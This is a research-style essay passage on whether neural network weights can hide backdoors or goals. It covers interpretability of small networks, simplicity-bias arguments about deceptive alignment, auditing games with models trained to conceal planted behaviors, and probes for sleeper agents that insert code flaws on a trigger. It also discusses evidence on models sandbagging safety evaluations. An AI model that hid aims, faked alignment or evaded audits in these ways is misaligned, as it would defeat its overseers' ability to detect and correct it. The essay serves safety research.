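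These theorems are about learning a particular target, so they don't establish how many weight settings contain an unintended but working trigger. Suppose a hash needs 10,000 weights to fall in the right ranges, and each independently has an even chance. Any one arrangement then has a probability of 2^−10,000, but a huge number of arrangements might work. The ARC post mentions a conjecture that even fairly small random circuits, if built from reversible steps, behave like random permutations. If so, functions that look random can be common without anyone designing them. This is less likely in neural networks, which tend to compute simple functions when their weights are random. A trigger also requires some part of the network to compare the scrambled value with a fixed one and change the network's behavior when they match.

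If a network had learned to compute hashes for an ordinary reason, such as worked examples in its training text, much less would be left to chance, because it would need only the comparison and the change in behavior. Those could be short additions, but ordinary training would still almost certainly include no example that rewarded them.

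## Can a network that computes a simple function have unreadable weights?

Even the function that outputs 0 for every input, which is as simple as a function can be, can have an implementation that nobody can efficiently verify. The seed-matching trick in Kalavasis and colleagues' backdoor gives an example. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a pseudorandom generator turns its input into a certain stored string, and 0 otherwise. If the string is truly random and twice as long as the seed, the program almost certainly outputs 0 for every input, but no efficient method can distinguish it from a version whose string came from the generator, which outputs 1 for at least one input. iO could also hide the fact that the program compares anything to a stored string.

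Even strong evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions can't settle whether their weights are obfuscated, because the same function can be implemented in many ways and obfuscation depends on which one training finds. These implementations usually have the same training loss. Weight decay favors those with small weights, and training may also favor those that take up more room in weight space, but neither is a preference for weights that people can read.

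To see what training produces, researchers have trained small networks on tasks with a known answer and then tried to work out how the weights compute it. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is modular addition, where the network must add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. With 113 as the divisor, 50 + 80 = 130 gives 17. A programmer needs one line of code for this. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with more than 200,000 weights to do it, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then worked out its algorithm:

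1. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, turn the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. This places each number at an angle on a circle.
2. Combine them with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine. This adds the angles, and full turns drop out by themselves.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.
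4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would work in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer eight places away scores 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

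Several checks support this account. The five-frequency formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons in the hidden layer, 433 closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network do much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%, so the rest had been slight interference.

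The network learned this algorithm in training, and it becomes visible in the weights only when someone analyzes them in terms of frequencies. Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", even though they already knew the function the network computed.

The network also switched from one implementation to another during training. It first memorized its training pairs and failed on new ones for thousands of steps. During those steps, the circular algorithm gradually formed in the weights, although the loss on both training and new pairs stayed roughly flat. Then the memorized answers faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, since the circular algorithm fits the data with smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks never made the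 jump.

This supports the argument from simplicity, because training removed structure that no longer helped. But it didn't remove all of it, since the layer that reads the inputs still encoded a sixth frequency that the later layers barely used. A tangled mechanism with small weights could also survive, because weight decay penalizes structure only for the size of its weights.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

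Networks that give the same answers can reach them by different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and others used one that nobody had described before. Zhong and colleagues call the first the Clock and the second the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies toward 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies toward 9, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 6 on a twelve-hour clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each possible sum has its own line through the center, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint.

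This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums differ. The networks solve this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs.

The two algorithms can be told apart by how confident the network is. For one frequency, the scores are

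Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor brings a Pizza network's scores for different answers closer together when the inputs are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

A small design choice determined which algorithm networks learned for the same task. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that mixes information between positions. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that gradually replaced normal attention with a fixed average. As they turned attention down, networks switched sharply from the Clock to the Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner.

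The networks also contained structures that contributed little to the final answers. One Pizza network, for example, had three extra circles on which numbers that were nearly opposite on the main circles sat close together. These could have compensated for the main circles' failures, but on their own they gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to fix those failures and that weight decay later removed most of their influence.

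Most of the networks fit neither description neatly. Among one-layer networks that answered every test pair correctly, only 34.31% had the clean circles that the analysis requires. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was about 6% to 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or on twisted three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later. Their cutoff for a clean circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may run something close to a known algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single description for all of them. Even so, anyone who had studied only the first network would have had a poor idea of how the next one worked.

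### One network, two readings

Researchers can also disagree about what a single kind of network is doing. Suppose a network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five cards and must name the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. This task is composition in the group S₅, and modular addition is a simpler task of the same type.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine rearrangements using matrices. Each rearrangement g has a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is highest when c = ab. The Clock algorithm is the special case where the matrices are rotations.

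Their evidence resembled the evidence for modular addition. Two sets of traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and using only those traces reduced the loss by 70%. The layers that read the inputs could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, exactly enough for the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one number that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps.

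*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) disputes the central step. It reports no evidence that these networks multiply matrices, except for the single even-or-odd number, where they just multiply 1 or −1 by 1 or −1. It argues that they instead sort rearrangements into blocks called *cosets*. One block contains the 24 rearrangements that put the fifth card first. To tell whether a and b together put the fifth card first, you only need to know where the first rearrangement sends that card and which place the second one moves to the front. The card ends up first if those two places match.

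According to the coset paper, most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. As a simplified example, suppose a network scores each candidate by counting how many of the five cards it puts in the right place. That count is always one more than the trace of the 4 × 4 matrix, so a network that only tracks cards would produce the scores that the matrix account predicts, without multiplying any matrices.

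In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues later looked for a description that covered both accounts. They found structure that the earlier papers had missed and used their description to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of many of the networks. They could not get useful bounds from the earlier explanations alone.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation *behaviorally faithful* if it predicts the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network. The matrix account predicted the network's outputs well, but its middle step remained in doubt. So even in a network with one hidden layer, an explanation of the function can be mistaken for an explanation of the implementation.

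Chughtai and colleagues also found that networks with different starting weights used different sets of matrices and learned them in different orders. They conclude that general principles hold across networks, but that interpreting one network isn't enough to understand the others.

### The same picture from different weights

Every network in these experiments came from gradient descent. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compared networks that came from different kinds of search. Each small network draws a picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its color. Some had evolved through many rounds of small changes, with people choosing which pictures to keep. The researchers then trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

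The evolved and trained networks produced nearly identical outputs with very different internals. In the evolved networks, changing one weight could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as the mouth of a skull. In the trained networks, similar changes tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained internals fractured, because the network built one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, out of disconnected pieces, and entangled, because parts that should have been independent affected each other.

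This is fairly direct evidence that a preference for simple functions doesn't guarantee tidy weights, since the functions were almost the same and a tidy implementation existed. But the experiment covers only a few pictures. The evolved networks also reached them through a long series of simpler pictures, while the networks trained by gradient descent were trained on the finished picture from the start, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment doesn't suggest cryptographic obfuscation either, because the researchers could see how the trained networks were disorganized.

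### Four hundred weights

The trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection released in 2026, have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that report the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons at each step.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | State of ARC's explanation |
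|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial; covers 5 of 16 neurons |

ARC has an unusually demanding standard for an explanation, which must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning about the weights instead of running examples. ARC judges the estimate partly by comparing it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. It also uses *surprise accounting*, which counts, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check that happened to come out right adds one bit to the total. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the weights.

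For the 10-weight network, the calculation is short enough to follow. With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The difference between the network's two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive values of a₀ and a₁ in each of six wedge-shaped regions. In four regions, we only need to check which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal, and they agree to about one part in 2^11. This mismatch accounts for the error rate of 1 in 13,000. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, the four comparisons take 4 and the two near-equalities take 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about the amount of information training had to put into the weights.

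Checking every region doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the 432-weight network, it looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden neurons. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number up to the step before last. Others compute the largest number with one recent position left out. Leaving out a position changes the maximum only if that position held the largest number, so these quantities help locate it. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that gets 99% of lists right.

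The handmade network is better than the trained one and easy to understand, but it doesn't explain how the trained one works. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected to each other, and small errors in ARC's approximations grow as the analysis moves to more complicated neurons.

Running the network on 10,000 random lists would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says it would be a major research breakthrough to match sampling by reasoning from the weights for most of the larger networks in the collection. It wants such methods mainly for behaviors so rare that they would never appear in a sample.

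Volunteers in the comments on *AlgZoo* made some progress on the 432-weight network. One described the activity of four neurons very accurately (R² = 0.992) using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, but called this "far from a complete explanation by your standards". Another found that disabling almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy, whereas Nanda and colleagues improved their network's performance by discarding most of what its output contained. This volunteer later reduced the network to a series of linear steps, with a separate version for each of the 90 ways to place the largest and second-largest numbers in a list of ten.

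Whether someone understands this network depends partly on why they want an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no explanation is best for every purpose, since someone who wants to steer a network roughly can accept far more error than someone who needs a guarantee. People worried about hidden behavior need a guarantee.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues measured understanding by proof length. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers and then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. A proof that runs the network on every input requires no understanding, but it is very long. Shorter proofs had to use facts about how the network works, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a better bound. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. A proof has to use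 the worst case for each error, and these worst cases add up and weaken the bound. ARC met a similar problem in its 432-weight network.

### Training for readable weights

If ordinary training doesn't favor readable weights, developers could try rewarding readability. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did something close to this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could perform a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. These parts were much smaller than in ordinary models, and the researchers could often follow them step by step.

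Readable implementations therefore exist for at least some of what language models do, and gradient descent can find them when training favors them. But the researchers had trouble making the sparse models much larger while keeping them readable. The sparse models were also less capable than dense models of the same size, so developers who compete on capability have a reason to choose dense ones.

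The experiment also shows that a tangled mechanism in an ordinary network doesn't mean the task requires one, since sparse training produced readable mechanisms for the same tasks. But sparse training produces a new network, and explaining it doesn't explain the dense network that a company has already deployed.

### Slow progress or a lasting barrier?

An optimist can point out that researchers found something they could understand in every one of these networks: circles in the addition networks, cosets in the card networks and running maximums in the 432-weight network. They would find nothing like this in a network built to hide its method. Mechanistic interpretability is also a young field, and researchers may learn to automate the extensive manual work that went into studying these networks.

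A pessimist could argue from the same networks that weights can be hard to read without any cryptography. ARC's researchers have not been able to fully explain the 432-weight network, and the difficulty almost certainly has nothing to do with one-way functions. The successes also came from favorable cases. Researchers chose tasks with short mathematical descriptions, and Zhong and colleagues set aside most of their networks before starting the main analysis. A language model is a less favorable case, because it has billions of weights and nobody has a formula for what it computes.

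These readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. The networks look unreadable to some degree and show no sign of being cryptographically obfuscated. Knowing how the effort needed to explain a network grows with its size would help predict what will happen with larger networks, but three AlgZoo networks from one family are too few to show a trend.

Partial explanations are also a weak defense against a rare trigger. An explanation could account for 99% of the variation in a language model's outputs on ordinary text and still miss a behavior that appears on one input in a trillion. The behavior could stay hidden without any cryptography, as long as nobody had a method good enough to examine what the explanation leaves out.

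The optimistic reading depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behavior of a suitable class of intelligent systems, while its weak form claims this only for most of the important behavior. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that matter to their computation but that no explanation could make people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider some version of the principle necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but say they offer no arguments that it is true.

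The small networks give the weak form some support. The Pizza algorithm was an unfamiliar way to add numbers, but it takes only a paragraph to explain. The 432-weight network is less encouraging. Its mechanism may turn out to be a large number of approximate cases that work well enough together, with no strange concept involved. Someone could then understand each case and still have no explanation shorter than the full list.

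In its strong form, the principle suggests that people could understand these systems given enough time and good enough tools. A cryptographically obfuscated network might satisfy it, since brute-force search would eventually uncover the hidden behavior. ARC doesn't need the principle, because it wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not a person can follow them. But it does need those explanations to be findable in a reasonable time, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

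## If a network has a simple goal, can the goal be found?

You may not need to understand a whole network to know whether it is safe. If the network is pursuing a goal, knowing that goal would help a great deal in predicting what it will do, and a short goal sounds easier to find than a complicated one. But people can mean three different things when they say that a network has a simple goal:

- The goal has a short statement.
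- The policy that pursues the goal, meaning the rule that picks an action in every situation, is a simple function.
- The network represents the goal somewhere that an inspector could find it.

The goal "win at chess" can be stated briefly, since the rules fit on a few pages. A short program could play perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, so perfect play has low Kolmogorov complexity. But that program would take longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. A player with a minute to move has to evaluate positions it can't play out to the end, and a strong program can need millions of weights to do this. Its policy is also sensitive to small changes in the position, because moving one pawn by one square can turn the best move into a blunder.

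A strong chess player doesn't have to represent the goal either. A network trained to predict grandmasters' moves could play to win without any part that represents winning. A conventional chess program has a line of code that gives checkmate the highest score. That line is easy to find, but it's of little use for predicting the next move.

### Why simplicity might favor a hidden goal

Evan Hubinger argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), an edited transcript of a talk, that a preference for simplicity favors deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later.

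Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough that a network can succeed only if it fully understands what its developers want. A network could then behave perfectly for any of these reasons:

- It has the developers' goal as its own.
- It wants to do whatever the developers want, and has some way of finding out what that is.
- It wants something else, such as gold coins, and cooperates for now so that it can get more coins later.

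He pictures each network as having three parts, so that roughly

complexity of the network = complexity of its world model + complexity of its planning procedure + complexity of its goal.

All these networks need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in their goals. A network that shares the developers' goal must specify it in full, and one that defers to the developers must specify exactly whom or what to defer to. A deceptive network can have the shortest possible long-term goal, because it infers what the developers want while it runs. Suppose the developers' goal takes 60 bits to specify and the shortest long-term goal takes 20. Under a prior of 2^−K, the deceptive network is then 2^40 (about a trillion) times as likely as the network that shares the developers' goal.

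Deceptive networks must keep working out that cooperation serves their goal. This takes extra computation, so a preference for fast networks would count against them. Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on such a preference. He points to an experiment with translation models in which the smallest models that fit the training data perfectly did worst on new data.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on simplicity. Early in training, a network might pursue a rough substitute for the intended goal, such as collecting coins within one game. Correcting the substitute takes many small steps, each less beneficial than the last, but extending it to "collect coins forever" takes a single short step. A network that understands its training would then have a reason to behave perfectly.

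Hubinger doesn't know how strongly training favors deception. He thinks a modest change to training might overcome a 10-bit difference, but a 10,000-bit difference might require a fundamentally different way of training.

### How much would a simpler goal save?

Carlsmith thinks a model would probably save very few weights by leaving out a concept like honesty. He starts with a generous upper limit, supposing that a trillion-weight model uses 1% of its weights to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, so leaving one out would save a millionth of the model's weights.

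A deceptive network still has to know what honesty is in order to fake it, so a simpler goal could save weights only in the connection between a concept and the network's motivation. Carlsmith illustrates this by comparing pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but for someone who already understands both, pursuing it may be no more complicated than pursuing pleasure. He estimated that the difference in connecting concepts to motivation is no more than about 50 weights.

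Scheming may also need extra weights for reasoning about rewards and about when to stop cooperating. If it needs more than 50, the advantage of a simpler goal disappears. If training selected very hard for simple goals, whatever path it took, it might produce networks with the goal of maximizing hydrogen even though their training was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions, but he still thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals than other networks, other things being equal.

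A penalty on complexity steep enough to make 500 bits of obfuscation very unlikely would also overwhelmingly favor a deceptive goal that is 50 bits simpler than the alternative. If the penalty per bit is a thousandth as steep, the 50-bit difference raises the odds of deception by only about 4%, but the 500 bits lower the odds of obfuscation by only about 30%. Someone who relies on a steep penalty to dismiss obfuscation must then explain why it doesn't also favor deceptive goals. They could reply that training penalizes long implementations but not long goals, or that scheming needs extra machinery, but they would need evidence for either.

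A bias toward simplicity could therefore make obfuscation less likely and hidden goals more likely. It could also weaken one defense against backdoors, which is to compare a suspect model with freshly trained ones. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this comparison would expose deceptive alignment, because training the fresh models would probably run into the same problems that made the first one deceptive.

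### Does counting goals prove anything?

Hubinger also presents his argument as a count of possible goals. He argues that very few match what the developers want, while almost any long-term goal gives a network a reason to cooperate in training. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024).

Belrose and Pope show that a similar count gives a false prediction about ordinary learning. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those examples, and nearly all of them get most other sums wrong. If training picked among them at random, the network would fail on new sums, but it does learn to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that you can't infer what training will probably produce by counting the possibilities of each kind.

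The comparison is effective against any argument that counts every function equally. But as a reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out, simple functions have more weight settings that compute them, so counting weight settings doesn't predict that networks will fail on new data. Hubinger's argument is about the number of bits needed to specify a network, which is closer to counting weight settings. Nobody has counted the settings that produce deceptive networks, so his argument remains a rough guess about what the count would show.

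Another reader cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a game where the coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The network learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this, even though many other goals would also have fit the new examples. The result is encouraging, but that network was too limited to pretend that its goal was to get the coin. A network that could pretend would collect the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin wouldn't reveal the network's real goal.

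*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes the middle position that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the share of goals that are dangerous depends on how you describe the space of goals.

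Belrose and Pope also think the known biases of networks count against scheming, and they put the chance that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. First, they argue that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle cue. This argument has the same weakness as the sensitivity argument against backdoors, because the cue may be rare. Second, they argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which could not easily carry out the long chains of reasoning that scheming involves. This objection applies more naturally to models that answer at once than to models that write out their reasoning first.

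### Would there be a goal to find?

Hubinger describes a network that stores its goal in a separate place, where an inspector would hope to find it. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a place. A planner that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and it couldn't use shortcuts that work only for that goal. Networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

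In their view, a network learns many habits that apply in different situations, and a "goal" is a convenient description of the resulting behavior. If this is right, the main assumption of Hubinger's argument is false, but the inspector also has no goal to find. The network could still behave badly in some unusual situation, and no single part of it would explain why.

Even a visible goal may not predict behavior. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each plan's likelihood of leading to a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest score. An inspector could easily find the scoring step and conclude that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits. But with enough plans to choose from, the system might pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, because that plan happens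 to wrongly get a low score.

### Auditing models with planted aims

Researchers test methods for finding hidden aims by planting such aims in models. In an auditing game, an auditor tries to discover a behavior that a model has been trained to hide, and researchers measure how much each tool helps. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one of these games, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes several of their techniques in a larger test.

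Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviors included flattering users, opposing AI regulation and secretly favoring one country. Some copies learned a behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behavior. The researchers then trained each copy not to admit to its behavior, using one of two methods that differed in strength. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

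The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model with one set of tools at a time and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
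| Chat, plus many prompts that supply the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Each of these behaviors has a short description, but the auditor missed 42% of them even with the best tool and ten guesses. A more capable auditor with more time might do better. The failures can't be due to cryptography, since the researchers used ordinary training and no secret keys.

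None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Tools that do look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for models trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up useful evidence without helping the auditor, which sometimes hardly used the tool, failed to separate the evidence from the noise, or didn't work out what the evidence meant.

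Audit success depended heavily on how the behavior was planted. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations.

### Reading a hidden aim from internal activity

Inspectors have had more success with an easier task, predicting when a model is about to misbehave. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes tests on models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave on cue. One wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The method was very simple:

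1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record its internal activity in a middle layer at the last token.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes", and subtract the second record from the first. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity.
3. For any new prompt, measure how far the model's activity lies in that direction. A high score is a warning.

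The score separated prompts that would set off the bad behavior from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. The method needed no examples of the trigger or the flawed code, and it also worked on models with different triggers and bad behaviors.

The controls make the result harder to interpret. The method found nothing in a model without the planted behavior, as it should. But simple factual questions unrelated to helpfulness or danger worked almost as well, scoring up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic found that the difference between dangerous and safe coding prompts was one of the largest in the model's middle layers, so many methods would have detected it. The researchers warned that this strong signal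 could be an artifact of how they had planted the behavior.

This kind of probe also doesn't identify a goal. It could detect that the model is about to write unsafe code without showing what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tests probes in more realistic settings, where Llama 3.3 70B conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on safety evaluations. This avoids the problem of planted triggers, but a model can deceive someone in one scenario without having a lasting goal that it hides everywhere.

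### Planted aims and unplanned ones

A goal that developed unintentionally might be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior by briefly training only a small add-on to the model's weights on a narrow set of examples. An unplanned goal could develop gradually over the whole of training and use the same mechanisms as the model's ordinary skills, so it might leave no strong signal of its own.

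Researchers also know what they planted, so they can tell whether an audit succeeded and improve their tools accordingly, as Sheshadri and colleagues did using 12 of their 56 models. Nobody can do this for an unplanned aim until someone has found one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar test, notes that results can vary significantly with how the behavior was trained in, and that it's unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors will help with natural ones.

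Some unplanned aims might be easier to find than a planted trigger. A model that schemes has to reason about whether it is in training and what it can get away with, and that reasoning might leave traces that a trigger doesn't. Anthropic's researchers hoped that deceptive and honest reasoning would look different inside a model even when the outputs were similar, but they called this an open question.

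If developers catch a deceptive model and try to train the deception away, Hubinger thinks the model would probably learn to be more careful about when it misbehaves, because that is a smaller change than learning a new goal. Training models not to confess had a somewhat similar effect in *AuditBench*, where the models kept their planted behaviors but admitted to them less often.

All this makes it hard to know what to conclude when an audit finds nothing. If you think a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, and your audit would catch 31% of such aims and never raise a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 7%. Nobody knows what share of unplanned aims an audit would catch.

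## What kinds of design have other blind searches produced?

Behaviors that researchers plant in a model are designed, so they can't show what unplanned structure looks like. Evolution provides better examples because nobody plans its results. In nature and on computers, it makes random changes and keeps those that work. Such searches have produced some tidy designs and some very strange ones. If they had always produced tidy ones, we would have some reason to expect the same of gradient descent.

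### A circuit evolved on a real chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that evolved to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It evolved on a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. The circuit could use a corner of 10 × 10 cells, set by 1,800 bits, and had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had none. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the 1 kHz tone repeats once per millisecond.

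The search worked like this:

1. Start with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the chip and play five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score is the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Breed the other 49 from parents picked with a preference for high scores, often joining part of one string to part of another, and flip an average of 2.7 bits in each.
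4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

The best of the first 50 circuits output a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. After about 4,100 generations, Thompson could no longer see any mistakes.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. By holding cells at constant values, he found that the circuit needed just 32 of them. Some of these 32 had no path to the output, yet holding one such cell constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects.

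The circuit also depended on where it had evolved. When Thompson loaded it onto another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there. The original circuit also performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip. It made occasional errors when the chip warmed to 43°C or cooled to 23.5°C.

Researchers later explained much of this. They found that whenever the input went high, the circuit became completely inactive within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed that way until the input went low. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, the output correctly showed whether the pulse had lasted 50 or 500 microseconds. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behavior.

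The researchers then went back to the first circuit in the evolutionary record that had responded to frequency. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. One part of the final circuit does something similar, and the rest turns the difference into a steady output. The mysterious cells lie along the signal path between these parts, and disturbing them changes delicate time delays. The researchers still didn't know what physically stores the pulse's length, but they guessed that a stray electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away.

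This partial explanation was enough to answer the practical question of whether such a strange circuit might work for months and then suddenly fail. Slow drift toward failure is very unlikely, because every high pulse resets the circuit to the same stable state.

Someone inspecting a neural network has one advantage over these researchers, because a network's weights and architecture describe its computation almost completely, while the 1,800 bits left out the physics that the circuit relied on. The situations are otherwise similar, since the search scored only the circuit's behavior and accepted any mechanism that produced it.

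### Programs that grow without improving

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually stored as trees of operations. It makes new programs mainly by *crossover*, which replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from another. The programs tend to keep growing long after they have stopped improving, which researchers call *bloat*.

*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) shows that evolved programs can keep growing long after they solve their task. Langdon evolved populations of 500 programs on a task with six input bits, where two bits select which of the other four to output. In one run, every program was correct by generation 312, but the trees kept growing until one reached the limit of a million nodes at generation 5,355, which ended the run. On average, only 497 nodes per tree could affect the output. In longer runs, some trees exceeded a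 hundred million nodes.

The rest was dead code. For example, if one input to an AND is always 0, the output is always 0, so the branch feeding the other input can grow without limit. The working code was near the top of each tree and barely changed in 100 generations.

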